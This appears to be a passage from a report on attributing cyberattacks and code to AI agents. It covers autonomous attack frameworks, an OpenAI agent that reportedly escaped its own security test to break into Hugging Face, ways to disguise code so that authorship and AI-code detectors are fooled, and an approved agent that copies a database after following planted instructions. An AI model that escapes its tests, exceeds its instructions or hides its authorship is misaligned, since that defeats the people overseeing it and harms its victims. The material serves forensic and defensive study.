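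Two weak signs that an AI agent carried out an attack don't always add up to strong evidence, because both can have the same cause. If a model writes a program with 200 threads, that program explains both the comments in the code and the speed of the attack, and neither shows that a model was making decisions during the attack. A correction that depends on the victim's last reply is separate evidence of decisions made during the attack, because the program's author could not have seen that reply in advance.

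### Four cases on the same points

The evidence in the most widely reported case of late 2026 comes from files on an exposed server. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew attention to a framework called exploit_agent. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), it was designed to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, work out what flaw the update had fixed, write an attack and run it automatically. The framework was connected to several language models.

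The server also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords, planting web shells and removing rival attackers' web shells. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code. One comment told the user to enter access keys in the settings file instead of a chat. This sounds like a chatbot's advice to its user. If so, a model may have written the comment in the language of their conversation.

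These files show that someone had built or installed a system that could attack without asking for approval. Because the server also held stolen data, they are stronger evidence than a Claude configuration file in a software project, which may never have been used. But the other scripts on the server could have collected some of that data. Connecting a particular theft to an unattended run would require a log of that run or matching traces on the victim's machine.

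| | JadePuffer | exploit_agent | Unit 42's web-shell campaigns | PaperCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | More than 600 payloads | The framework, its settings, other scripts and victims' data | Scripts and the timing of commands | Code, target lists and an agent's notes |
| Inferred | A model ran the whole extortion | Models went from security update to attack without approval | Agents took over after the first break-in | An agent helped to build and repair the attack program |
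| Human direction | Someone set the agent running | Someone had to set it up and supply keys | Attackers gained the first access and handed over control | A user gave tasks, interrupted a scan and received a permission request |
| Left open | Who chose the target and supplied the database password | Which thefts came from unattended runs | Whether anyone prompted the agents between commands | Which decisions the model made alone |

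In the JadePuffer case, the attacker logged in to the database server with its main administrator password, but Sysdig never saw the attacker find that password and doesn't know where it came from. The operator may have supplied it along with the target. If so, a person made two of the most important choices before the captured attack began. Clark also had no access to the agent's instructions or settings, so "end-to-end" can only describe the part of the operation that Sysdig saw.

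ManageEngine says that Sysdig has not disclosed how many victims JadePuffer had. The consistency between sessions is evidence that one operator used a similar setup more than once, but it doesn't show how such agents usually behave.

The PaperCut case has the clearest evidence of human direction, but that may be because investigators found more of the attacker's own notes. No person is visible in the other cases, but that doesn't establish how autonomous the agents were, because a victim's logs would look much the same if the operator had been messaging the agent every few minutes.

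### Claims to be the first autonomous attack

Otto's headline calls the exploit_agent operation the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Google's wording is narrower. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls it "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using models to automate finding a flaw, writing the attack code and using it to break in. Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

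Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, is more careful still. In the same article, he describes a system designed to turn a newly released fix into "an attempted break-in" with nobody directing the individual steps. His description covers what the system was built to do and leaves open how many break-ins succeeded without help. The reported files support this description better than the others.

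Several earlier cases could qualify for the title under a different definition. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* described a fully automated attack by an agent on 29 May 2026. In July Clark called JadePuffer the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. The Hunt.io case is from the same month. Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign, which relied on a provider's logs, put the AI's share of the work at 80 to 90 per cent. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that this figure met with scepticism.

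An even stronger candidate is an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. No criminal was operating the agent. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by an employee of the security company TrendMicro, describes how it escaped from OpenAI's own security test and carried out the attack with nobody typing commands. The incident contradicts the broader claim that no agent had carried out a whole attack before November, but not Google's claim, which concerns attackers who deploy agents deliberately.

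The word "autonomous" is also unclear in reports that don't claim a first. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source agent framework, to breach targets "autonomously". But EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that Unit 42 found human operators ran the 25 operations, which targeted at least 19 organisations. Both descriptions can be true if people chose and started the operations and agents carried out the steps. Cisco Talos used the weaker term "semi-autonomous" for another attacker, whose agent refined attacks and solved problems after the first break-in.

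A claim of autonomy is easier to check if it names the stages it covers. The exploit_agent files are evidence of automation from the security update to the attack, and the campaigns in Unit 42's November report are evidence of it from the web shell onwards. Neither is evidence that the decision to attack was automated. An investigator would need a complete record of the messages the agent received to show that nobody intervened during those stages, and no such record is public for any of the four cases in the table.

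## What deliberate disguise does to the tests

Most of the error rates for these tests come from people and agents who weren't trying to fool anyone. Someone who is trying may only want to hide, and succeeds if the test gives any wrong answer. They may want to imitate a particular author, such as a maintainer whose password they have stolen, which works only if the test names that author. Or they may want an agent's work to pass as a person's, or the reverse.

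Most of the measurements concern code, because a programmer can rewrite code without changing what it does. For example, renaming a variable or replacing a "for" loop with a "while" loop changes the features that a classifier measures.

### Hiding and imitating programmers

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, measured both hiding and imitation before coding agents existed. They collected C++ solutions by 204 contestants to the same eight Google Code Jam problems and rebuilt two classifiers that name the programmer. The random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues was right 90.4 per cent of the time on a problem absent from its training data, and a neural network was right 88.4 per cent of the time.

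They then wrote a program to attack both classifiers. It made small changes to a file, sent each new version to the classifier, and used the returned scores to decide which changes to keep. It had no access to the classifier's workings or training data. The program hid the author of 99 per cent of the files that the classifiers had attributed correctly, which cut accuracy to about 1 per cent. Most of these disguises changed fewer than five lines, and the files averaged 74 lines. Every altered program still gave the same output on the contest's test data.

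Imitation worked less often. Quiring and colleagues picked 20 contestants at random and tried to disguise each one's code as the work of each of the others:

| What the attacker had | Success against random forest | Success against neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores and two samples of the target's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| The classifier's scores only | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| Two samples and a substitute classifier trained on other files | 52% | not tested |

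Hiding is easier than imitating someone because there are more ways to succeed. With 204 candidates, someone who is hiding succeeds if the classifier gives any of 203 wrong names, while an imitator needs one in particular. An imitator may therefore have to change the code much more, because the target's style may be very different from their own. Samples of the target's code make imitation easier by showing the target's habits, but the classifier's scores alone were often enough. The difficulty also depends on the target, and two of the 20 contestants were hard to imitate well enough to fool the random forest.

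Still, a success rate of 70 or 80 per cent makes a stylistic match poor grounds for an accusation when somebody had a reason to forge it. Open-source maintainers are especially vulnerable to forgery because anyone can download years of their code. Quiring and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such methods to frame an innocent developer for malware.

Their experiment probably overstates how well a forgery would survive an investigation, because both classifiers had to attribute each file to one of the 204 contestants. A classifier that can return "none of these" might reject a file that only just resembles the target's work, much as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' random forest rejected files that got few votes. Human reviewers may not help much. Fifteen students and professionals each judged six files, knowing that three were altered, and were right 60 per cent of the time, compared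 with 50 per cent for guessing.

Ordinary tools can also remove evidence when no one is trying to hide. Many projects run an automatic formatter on every contribution. A classifier that used only layout, such as spacing and indentation, identified 27.5 per cent of the programmers before a formatter tidied the test files and 4.5 per cent afterwards.

### Rewriting code with a language model

An attacker no longer has to write a special program to disguise code, because a language model can rewrite it. Dipongkor and colleagues used GPT-4 to attack classifiers they had trained on LeetCode solutions by 198 programmers. They took 4,072 solutions that at least one of their language models had matched to the right programmer and asked GPT-4 to change each one in 28 different ways, which produced 114,016 rewrites. Only 41.85 per cent of these still passed LeetCode's tests. After the researchers discarded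 rewrites that GPT-4 had not carried out as asked, 35,498 remained for the attack.

The table's last column estimates accuracy under attack by multiplying the original accuracy by the share of rewrites that failed to fool the classifier. The estimate is approximate because some solutions produced more usable rewrites than others.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Rewrites that fooled it | Estimated accuracy under attack |
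|---|---|---|---|
| Older neural network | 32% | 42.2% | 19% |
| CodeBERT | 60% | 17.8% | 49% |
| ContraBERT_C | 66% | 15.7% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 74% | 28.7% | 53% |
| Code Llama | 69% | 56.6% | 30% |

DeepSeek-Coder was the most accurate on unaltered code but not on disguised code. Code Llama did worst of the language models, perhaps because the researchers only had the resources to retrain a small part of it.

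Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that most language models resist disguise better than the older network. That is true of the attack they used, but it was mild. Each rewrite made only one kind of change, and GPT-4 got no feedback from the classifier, whereas the 2019 program could combine changes and check the effect of each. When Dipongkor and colleagues tried an attack tool that uses the inner workings of the model it targets, renaming variables alone fooled five of the classifiers 67 to 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4's renaming had fooled the same five only 18 to 25 per cent of the time.

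The smaller models resisted disguise better than DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers found that these models relied on many features of the code at once, so a single kind of change left most of the evidence in place. This advantage would probably shrink against someone who made several kinds of change. Research on *clone detection*, the related task of recognising that two pieces of code do the same thing, gives some support for this. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS lost 2.24 points of F1 on Code Jam programs after a light set of rewrites, but 27.18 points after the full set. Among the simpler detectors, 21 of the 25 results that were above 90 per cent on unaltered code fell by at least 10 points.

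Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date by then. Their random forest identified the project that Java code came from, rather than the programmer, with 95.18 per cent accuracy. Code from the same projects appeared in training and testing, so much of that accuracy may reflect the projects' subject matter.

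In Pordanesh and Tan's test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rewrote ten code samples in eight ways, making 160 rewrites. The classifier failed to recognise 24 per cent of GPT-3.5's rewrites and 29 per cent of GPT-4's. With only ten samples, these rates depend heavily on which code the researchers chose. One sample escaped recognition in 12 of its 16 rewrites and another in none. Asking a model to copy the style of an example was the least effective approach, with 15 per cent of rewrites escaping recognition. That figure doesn't show how well the models imitated the example, because the researchers checked only whether the classifier stopped naming the original project.

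Of the 80 rewrites that could be tested in their original projects, 46 (58 per cent) compiled and passed all the tests, and eight (10 per cent) both worked and evaded the classifier. An evader today would probably do better, because a coding agent can run a project's tests and repair what it has broken. The broken rewrites in both studies therefore mean extra work for the evader more than protection for the investigator.

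A person who uses a model to rewrite their code may hide their identity, but the code may then be mistaken for an AI's. On AICD Bench, most of the human code that a model had completed or rewritten was classified as AI-written.

### Making AI-written code look human

Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, tested detectors on AI-written code made to look human. About half of it came from models told to write like a person, and the rest from models retrained to prefer human-like code. These are four of the results:

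| Detector | Disguised AI code it caught | Human code it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 10% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 16% |
| M4, built for prose | 73% | 60% |
| DroidDetect (larger version), trained on disguised code | 92% | 2% |

GPTZero flagged human code nearly five times as often as disguised AI code, so in this test its flag was evidence that a person had written the code. M4 caught 73 per cent of the disguised code but also flagged most of the human code. After Orel and colleagues retrained M4 on their own collection, it caught 67 per cent of the disguised code and wrongly flagged only 9 per cent of the human code.

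DroidDetect's result shows that a detector can learn to recognise kinds of disguise it was trained on. On AICD Bench, a trained detector also mistook only 7 per cent of the imitation samples for human code. But DroidDetect was tested on the same two kinds of disguise that were in its training data, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because those models cost too much to run.

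### Training a detector on its own mistakes

*Adversarial training* means training a detector on examples made to fool it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, used it to build CodeGPTSensor+ from an existing detector, CodeGPTSensor, which had been trained on pairs of Python or Java functions, one written by a person and one by ChatGPT. The original detector was accurate, but small edits could fool it. In one example, it classified a function as machine-written with 99.99 per cent confidence, then as human-written with 99.95 per cent confidence after the researchers renamed one variable.

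The training had three steps:

1. An attack program called MIST altered a tenth of the training functions, trying to make the detector change its verdict on each while leaving the function's behaviour intact.
2. Yin and colleagues mixed the altered functions with unaltered ones, in a ratio of three to seven, and kept the true label on each.
3. They trained the detector for one more round on the mixture, so that it learned to rely less on features that a small edit can change.

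| Test functions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Python, unaltered | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Python, altered | 0.260 | 0.969 |
| Java, unaltered | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Java, altered | 0.325 | 0.944 |

Yin and colleagues report accuracy gains on altered code of 272.8 per cent for Python and 190.8 per cent for Java. These percentages are large because the starting accuracies were low. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 71 percentage points for Python and 62 for Java.

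The starting accuracies may also make the original detector look weaker than it was. In a separate experiment, MIST's attacks succeeded against it on about 60 per cent of Python functions and 54 per cent of Java functions, which would leave accuracies of roughly 40 and 45 per cent. The altered test set therefore seems to overrepresent successful attacks. The improvement is real, but the way the researchers built the test partly explains the size of the relative gains.

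The other published scores show that the original detector made different kinds of error in the two languages, which accuracy alone hides. In Java, it caught only 6.5 per cent of the altered ChatGPT functions. In Python, it caught 69 per cent, but its precision was so low that it must have labelled nearly all the altered human functions as machine-written. Small changes can therefore make a person's code look like a model's, as well as the reverse. MIST was searching for changes that would fool the detector, so ordinary editing would have this effect much less often.

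The training also raised the share of altered human-written Java functions that the detector wrongly flagged, from about 4 per cent to about 13 per cent by the same calculation. False alarms on unaltered Java code did not rise.

All the altered functions in the table came from MIST, the program that had supplied the training examples. Yin and colleagues also tested three attack programs that had not supplied any. After training on MIST's examples, the detector correctly classified 96.1 per cent of the Python functions that one of these programs, MOAA, had used to fool the original detector. This is good evidence that the protection extends beyond a single attack program, though MIST borrows its way of choosing new variable names from MOAA. More importantly, these attacks were aimed at the original detector. A determined evader would attack the retrained one, and the study doesn't show how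 well it would resist.

Its results may not carry over to current agents either, because all the machine-written code came from one April 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers also relied on the design of their rewriting rules to keep the altered functions working, and did not run the functions to check.

### What an evader has to control

Code is among the easiest kinds of evidence to change. Kinds of evidence differ mainly in how much an evader has to control and for how long.

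| Evidence | What the evader must control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text: markers, messages, posts, code | The wording before publication | Very little; the evader can revise until satisfied |
| Tool: browser, automation software, connection | The software through which the agent acts | Its parts must remain consistent with one another |
| Timing: pauses, working hours, bursts | When every action happens, for as long as anyone is watching | Human-like pauses give up much of an agent's speed |
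| Records held by someone else | The record keeper's systems, or what reaches them | It usually takes a break-in or a stolen login |

Text is the weakest evidence against someone trying to hide, and sometimes the tool changes the text for them. Claude Code's leaked source code contained an "Undercover Mode" that removes the co-author line from commits, according to the blog post *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*. Trend Micro describes the mode as a way to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information.

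Disguising the tool takes more work because a website can compare several layers of evidence, but one browsing agent passed every check that Nilforushan and colleagues ran.

Timing is easy to disguise briefly, but keeping up the disguise for a week is hard. The University of Zurich's Reddit accounts only needed a random delay before each reply. An agent that works on software or breaks into a network has far more actions to space out, and pausing like a person during a break-in gives the victim more time to notice. But someone who is in no hurry can accept the delay, so slow activity isn't evidence of a human.

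An agent may be able to alter or delete any record under its control, so investigators need copies that someone else made and keeps. In late 2026, for example, attackers replaced code in the GitHub project of antd-img-crop, a programming library, while the version on the npm package registry stayed clean. Antipov (2026), in *В npm чисто, в GitHub — загрузчик шпиона. Хакеры подменили код библиотеки antd-img-crop*, reports that only the log of force pushes, which are uploads that overwrite a project's existing history, revealed the swap. The log was evidence of tampering, but it didn't show whether a person or an agent was responsible.

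Outside records have limits too. In August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, another programming tool, on npm. All ten had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Such a record can be accurate and still not show who controlled the build process. Similarly, provider logs can tie a session to an account that someone other than its owner was using.

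### Disguises that remain untested

None of these code experiments used a current agent working in a real project. The researchers disguised contest solutions, single functions and other short samples, using purpose-built programs, early GPT models or small open models. Claude Code or Codex can read the surrounding code, imitate it and check the result, which might make a disguise more convincing. Doing so might also leave new traces in the commits and the description.

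The lack of tests on disguised pull request text is a bigger gap, because that text is the best evidence for identifying which agent wrote a pull request. Ghaleb deleted the markers before testing AgenTag but didn't ask any agent to change how it writes. The closest substitute is in *Agent or Human?*, which compared agent and human commits of similar size and found that detectors performed close to chance for Claude Code. An agent that deliberately wrote like a person would presumably be at least as hard to detect.

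It is also unclear how well one agent could pose as another. If Devin copied Codex's short commit messages and branch names, a closed-set classifier might attribute the work to Codex with high confidence, and the investigator would then ask the wrong provider for logs.

An agent that imitates a particular maintainer could do the most damage. Ravich and Fire's detector ranked the PHP forgeries high on its list, but nothing suggests those attackers had studied the maintainers' style. An agent with a stolen password could read the maintainer's last 20 commits, the same ones the detector uses for comparison, before writing its own.

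Researchers have paid even less attention to people who pose as agents. Anyone can type a co-author line, and the altered Python functions suggest that a code detector might support the false claim. Someone who planted a flaw could then pass it off as an agent's mistake. The studies of pull requests can't show how often this happens, because they use the marker as proof that an agent did the work.

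## Weighing the evidence in a single case

A test's error rate describes how it performs over many cases. Someone judging a single pull request wants the probability that an agent wrote it, which depends on the test's error rate and the base rate, the share of such pull requests that agents wrote.

### How a good detector gives a poor verdict

Suppose a detector catches 89 per cent of agent-made pull requests and wrongly flags 11 per cent of human ones. A project runs it on 1,000 pull requests, of which agents made 100. The detector flags 89 of those, but it also flags 99 of the 900 that people wrote, so only 89 of its 188 flags (47 per cent) are right. If agents had made just ten of the 1,000, the detector would flag about nine of those and 109 human ones, so about 8 per cent of its flags would be right.

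These two rates are assumptions. They fit AgenTag's F1 of 0.89 for telling agents from people, but so do many other pairs. Each of these invented detectors would have an average F1 of about 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human cases:

| Agent work caught | Human work flagged | Flags that are right, 10% base rate | Flags that are right, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 82% | 29% |
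| 89% | 11% | 47% | 8% |
| 98% | 20% | 35% | 5% |

Published F1 scores therefore don't tell a maintainer how far to trust a flag. For that, researchers have to report the two rates separately.

The base rate is just as hard to find. A maintainer usually uses a detector when a contribution has no declared marker, so the relevant rate is the share of agent work among unmarked contributions, which nobody knows. Trying several plausible values is better than settling on one.

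### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures what the test contributes, whatever the base rate. It is the probability of the evidence if an agent did the work, divided by its probability if a person did. For one flag from the 89/11 detector, it is 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1. To apply it, write the base rate as odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying these odds by the flag's likelihood ratio of 8.1 gives 0.082, which is a probability of 0.082/1.082, or about 8 per cent. Counting flags gives the same answer. If there is no flag, the ratio is 0.11/0.89, or 0.12, which would lower a 10 per cent probability to 1.4 per cent.

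Forensic scientists use these ratios for DNA, glass and footprints, and have agreed on words to describe them. A 2015 guideline from ENFSI, the network of European forensic institutes, calls a ratio between 2 and 10 "weak support" and uses "strong support" only for 1,000 and above. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) is stricter about low ratios, treating those up to about 3 as no help and those from 3 to 10 as making the evidence only "slightly more probable" under one account than the other. One flag from a detector that sounds 89 per cent accurate falls in the 3-to-10 band.

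The Regulator also warns against the "transposed conditional", or prosecutor's fallacy. A flag may be eight times more probable if an agent wrote the pull request than if a person did, but that doesn't make an agent eight times more likely than a person to have written it. If agents write 1 per cent of pull requests, a person is still about 12 times more likely to have written the flagged one.

A ratio also compares only two explanations, and it can change greatly with the choice of the second. The ratio of 8.1 compares an agent with a person working unaided. If the real alternative is that a contributor wrote the code and had a chatbot translate the description into English, the flag is probably about as likely under either explanation, and the ratio is close to 1. ENFSI points out that both explanations in a pair can be false, and that a vague alternative such as "he has nothing to do with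 it" may inflate the ratio.

### When two flags count as one

If two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two flags with a ratio of 8.1 each have a combined ratio of about 65, enough to raise a 1 per cent probability to about 40 per cent. But if the second test measures the same thing as the first, it adds no evidence.

| Base rate | One flag | Two independent flags | Two flags that measure the same thing |
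|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 40% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 89% |

Most real pairs of tests are partly dependent, so the second test's ratio should come only from cases that the first test has flagged. Suppose that, among those cases, the second test flags 95 per cent of the agents' work and 60 per cent of people's. Its ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the two flags together raise the probability of an agent from 1 per cent to only about 11 per cent. The Forensic Science Regulator calls it "double-counting" to treat such results as independent.

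Many of the tests for agents share a cause in this way:

| Two results | An innocent cause of both |
|---|---|
| Flags on the description and on the commit messages | The contributor writes long, structured text, or the project has a template |
| Flags from two code detectors with similar training data | Human code unlike that data, which can mislead every detector at once |
| No mouse movement, and text that appears all at once | The visitor uses a keyboard and dictation software |
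| Posts through the night, at even intervals | The owner uses a scheduling tool |
| A Copilot line on each of 50 commits | One faulty editor setting |

Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests in the AIDev dataset that were labelled as human but that AgenTag ranked as most likely to be an agent's. Thirty had a structured template and commit messages in a conventional format, but only 14 of those disclosed AI help. People who filled in the template carefully may have written some of the other 16.

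Repeated flags on one person are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a contributor's natural style triggers a detector once, it will probably do so on the next ten pull requests too, so false alarms keep falling on the same few people. Anyone who treats those ten flags as independent results will wrongly become almost certain that an AI wrote the pull requests.

A text flag is stronger evidence when paired with a record that the contributor's writing style can't affect, such as a session transcript or a provider's log.

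### Error rates from the wrong conditions

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the two rates used to calculate it, and those can change completely on unfamiliar material. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prose detector on ten kinds of text, each time training it only on the other nine. The detector gave 60.4 per cent of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Even if every machine-written text had scored that high, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.604, or about 1.7, which is too low to be useful on the Regulator's scale. An investigator who saw only the score would think the text was almost certainly machine-written, and the average AUC in these tests, 0.934, would not have revealed the problem.

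The detector was still useful with a different cut-off. When Shen and colleagues set the cut-off for each unfamiliar kind of text so that only 1 per cent of its human samples were above it, the detector caught an average of 58.8 per cent of the machine-written ones, a ratio of about 59. Finding the right cut-off requires known human samples of the same kind as the disputed text, which is why a project's own old contributions are valuable.

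Vendors have advertised error rates measured under conditions that don't match how their products are used. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, acted against Workado, alleging that it had sold a detector for general use but had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing. According to CyberScoop, the company claimed 98 per cent accuracy, but in its developers' own tests on other writing the detector caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written text. The final order bars accuracy claims without reliable evidence. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53.2 per cent doesn't establish that by itself, because a detector that catches half of all AI text and almost never flags a person would be very useful. Computing the ratio also requires the rate of false flags.

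### What different decisions need

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens to the person if the verdict is wrong. No rule sets thresholds for software projects or platforms, but these seem reasonable:

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order a review queue | Some people wait longer | Any score that ranks better than chance |
| Ask a contributor | Offence, perhaps a lost volunteer | One flag, and a neutral question |
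| Remove an account | Lost work, income or reputation | Well above "more likely than not", from sources with different causes, after hearing the owner |
| Accuse someone in court | Damages or a conviction | A tested method with error rates for this kind of case, and records from someone other than the accuser |

A flag that is right only 8 per cent of the time still helps with the first decision, because the pull requests it picks out are eight times as likely as average to be an agent's. Ghaleb recommends the same limited use for AgenTag's unknown-agent score, which "supports triage rather than adjudication".

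The later decisions need far stronger evidence. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio must exceed 99 to make an agent more likely than not, and must be about 1,900 to bring the probability to 95 per cent. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the figures are 9 and 171. One flag with a likelihood ratio of 8.1 falls short of all four. Even 95 per cent is a poor standard for automatic removals, because a platform that removed 1,000 accounts, each with a 95 per cent probability of being run by an agent, would expect 50 of them to belong to people.

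Evidence used in court must also come from a reliable method. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article by the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, lists the factors that US courts consider under the *Daubert* test, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a "known or potential" error rate, and whether specialists accept it. A code detector that scores 0.98 on familiar code and 0.25 on unfamiliar code would be hard to defend because it has no single error rate.

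An expert must also be clear about which question the evidence helps answer. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes the source of a trace from the activity that left it and from the offence. By analogy, a text detector may help to show that a model wrote a commit message, but it can't show that the agent acted without direction, let alone that the contributor meant to deceive anyone.

### Two rulings on AI accusations

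The court rulings so far concern students, but the disputes are similar. In *Newby*, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave Orion Newby, a first-year student, zero on an essay after the detector Turnitin scored it as 100 per cent AI-generated. Newby, who is autistic and had worked with a tutor from the university's support programme, denied using AI. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. The university upheld the accusation without considering those results.

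Judge Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the university's finding of misconduct and ordered it to clear Newby's record. The university's rules allowed it to find misconduct only if misconduct was more likely than not, and required it to give Newby a meaningful chance to respond. But it ignored contrary evidence and did not let Newby choose an adviser, and the official who issued the finding also rejected the appeal. An email from the professor also undermined the accusation.

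The court ruled that Adelphi University had no rational basis for its finding against Orion Newby. It did not rule that he hadn't used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that it did, and it did not assess Turnitin's accuracy. The two negative results from other detectors don't automatically cancel Turnitin's positive one, because nobody gave error rates for any of the three. But leaving out the negative results was indefensible, and ENFSI asks examiners to include results that don't fit.

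Five days later, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in the exam and to inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. Yang had months of notice and a full hearing, with an advocate and cross-examination.

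A fair hearing makes a decision easier to defend, but it doesn't show how often the graders mistake a person's work for a model's, and nothing in Brown's account suggests that anyone measured this. One grader had also put the exam questions to an AI program and noticed similarities between its answers and Yang's. Those similarities are evidence of AI use only if answers written without AI would resemble the program's much less.

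GradPilot, a company that sells writing help to students, lists six such US lawsuits in its *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). Students had won one, schools had won two, and three were pending. It found no ruling that a detector was itself unlawful, and concludes that the decisions so far depended on procedure.

### Harm to the people accused

Newby received a zero and a misconduct record, and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. CBS News reports that the family hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion. Few contributors would go to court over a rejected patch, so a wrongful accusation in a software project is more likely to stand.

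People who write in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly accused. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student at an English university who told a misconduct panel they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The OIA, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the student won only in part because the OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion. Three of the four cases the OIA published in July 2025 involved international or second-language students.

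The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes another case, in which a postgraduate failed a module after Turnitin flagged their work, despite supplying earlier drafts and the correct sources. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned its reasoning. These cases show institutions imposing penalties without properly weighing the evidence, though they don't prove that the students avoided AI.

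GradPilot cites a Stanford study in which detectors flagged 61 per cent of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. At that rate, a flag on such a writer's text would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, even if the detector caught all AI text. The same bias could affect software projects, because the text of a pull request identifies agents far better than the code does, and many contributors write that text in a second language.

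The OIA's *Casework note* sets out a procedure that a project or platform could adapt. The accuser has to prove the case, share all the evidence (including the detector's report), and ask for notes and drafts. Decision-makers should consider whether disability or language explains the style, and give reasons for their decision. Programmers may have a local history of the work instead of drafts, such as abandoned branches and earlier versions. These records can clear someone, but many honest people don't keep them.

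### A reporting form

Forensic guidance suggests what an investigator should write down. This form has five entries, filled in for an invented case:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Did a model write the description of this pull request? (The report doesn't address who wrote the code or directed the work.) |
| Evidence | One text detector flagged it. The detector also flagged three earlier pull requests from the account, which count as the same evidence. There is no declared marker. |
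| Alternatives considered | The contributor wrote it unaided; a chatbot translated the contributor's own text; the project's template caused the flag. |
| Error rate under matching conditions | The detector flagged 22 of 200 descriptions from this project before 2021 (11%). People may write differently now. The 89% catch rate comes from other projects and older agents. |
| Confidence | Weak support for a model over an unaided person (ratio about 8, plausibly 5 to 12). No support for a model over translation. Enough to ask the contributor, but not to reject the work or penalise anyone. |

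The range of 5 to 12 accounts only for uncertainty about the false-flag rate. With a sample of just 200, the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 7 and 16 per cent. Uncertainty about the catch rate would widen the range of 5 to 12.

ENFSI advises examiners to write down what they would expect to find under each explanation before they look at the evidence, so that the results don't shape their expectations. The Forensic Science Regulator says examiners should not see irrelevant information, such as a suspect's previous convictions. For a pull request, that would include other maintainers' suspicions about the contributor. The Regulator also advises experts who have only one side's account to avoid the phrase "consistent with", because the findings may be just as consistent with the other side's account.

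## Finding who is responsible for an unsanctioned agent

Even when investigators are sure that an agent did something, they may not know who set it running or whether that person had permission. Take an invented case. A company discovers that an agent copied its customer database to an outside server at two in the morning, through an account belonging to an employee called Priya. The database server recorded the account, the time, the queries and the network address they came from. Any of three explanations could lie behind those entries:

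| Explanation | Records that would support it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider stole Priya's password and used an agent | A login from an unknown device; no sign of an agent on the company's machines | Priya may have bought a new laptop |
| Priya ran an agent without permission | The agent's program and session history on her laptop; an AI account in her name; no approval on file | A thief who controls the laptop can start an agent there |
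| An agent the company had approved exceeded its instructions | The approval, the exact instructions, the agent's permissions and a log of its actions | The instructions may have been vague enough to allow the copy |

The company might call the police, discipline Priya or withdraw its own agent, depending on the answer. Showing that an agent exceeded its instructions requires the most complete record, because someone has to compare the instructions with the actions. That record must also include whatever the agent read. A stranger can plant instructions in a web page or an email, and an approved agent might follow them. If one does and the log holds only the employees' prompts, the agent will seem to have made the copy on its own initiative.

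### From the activity to a person

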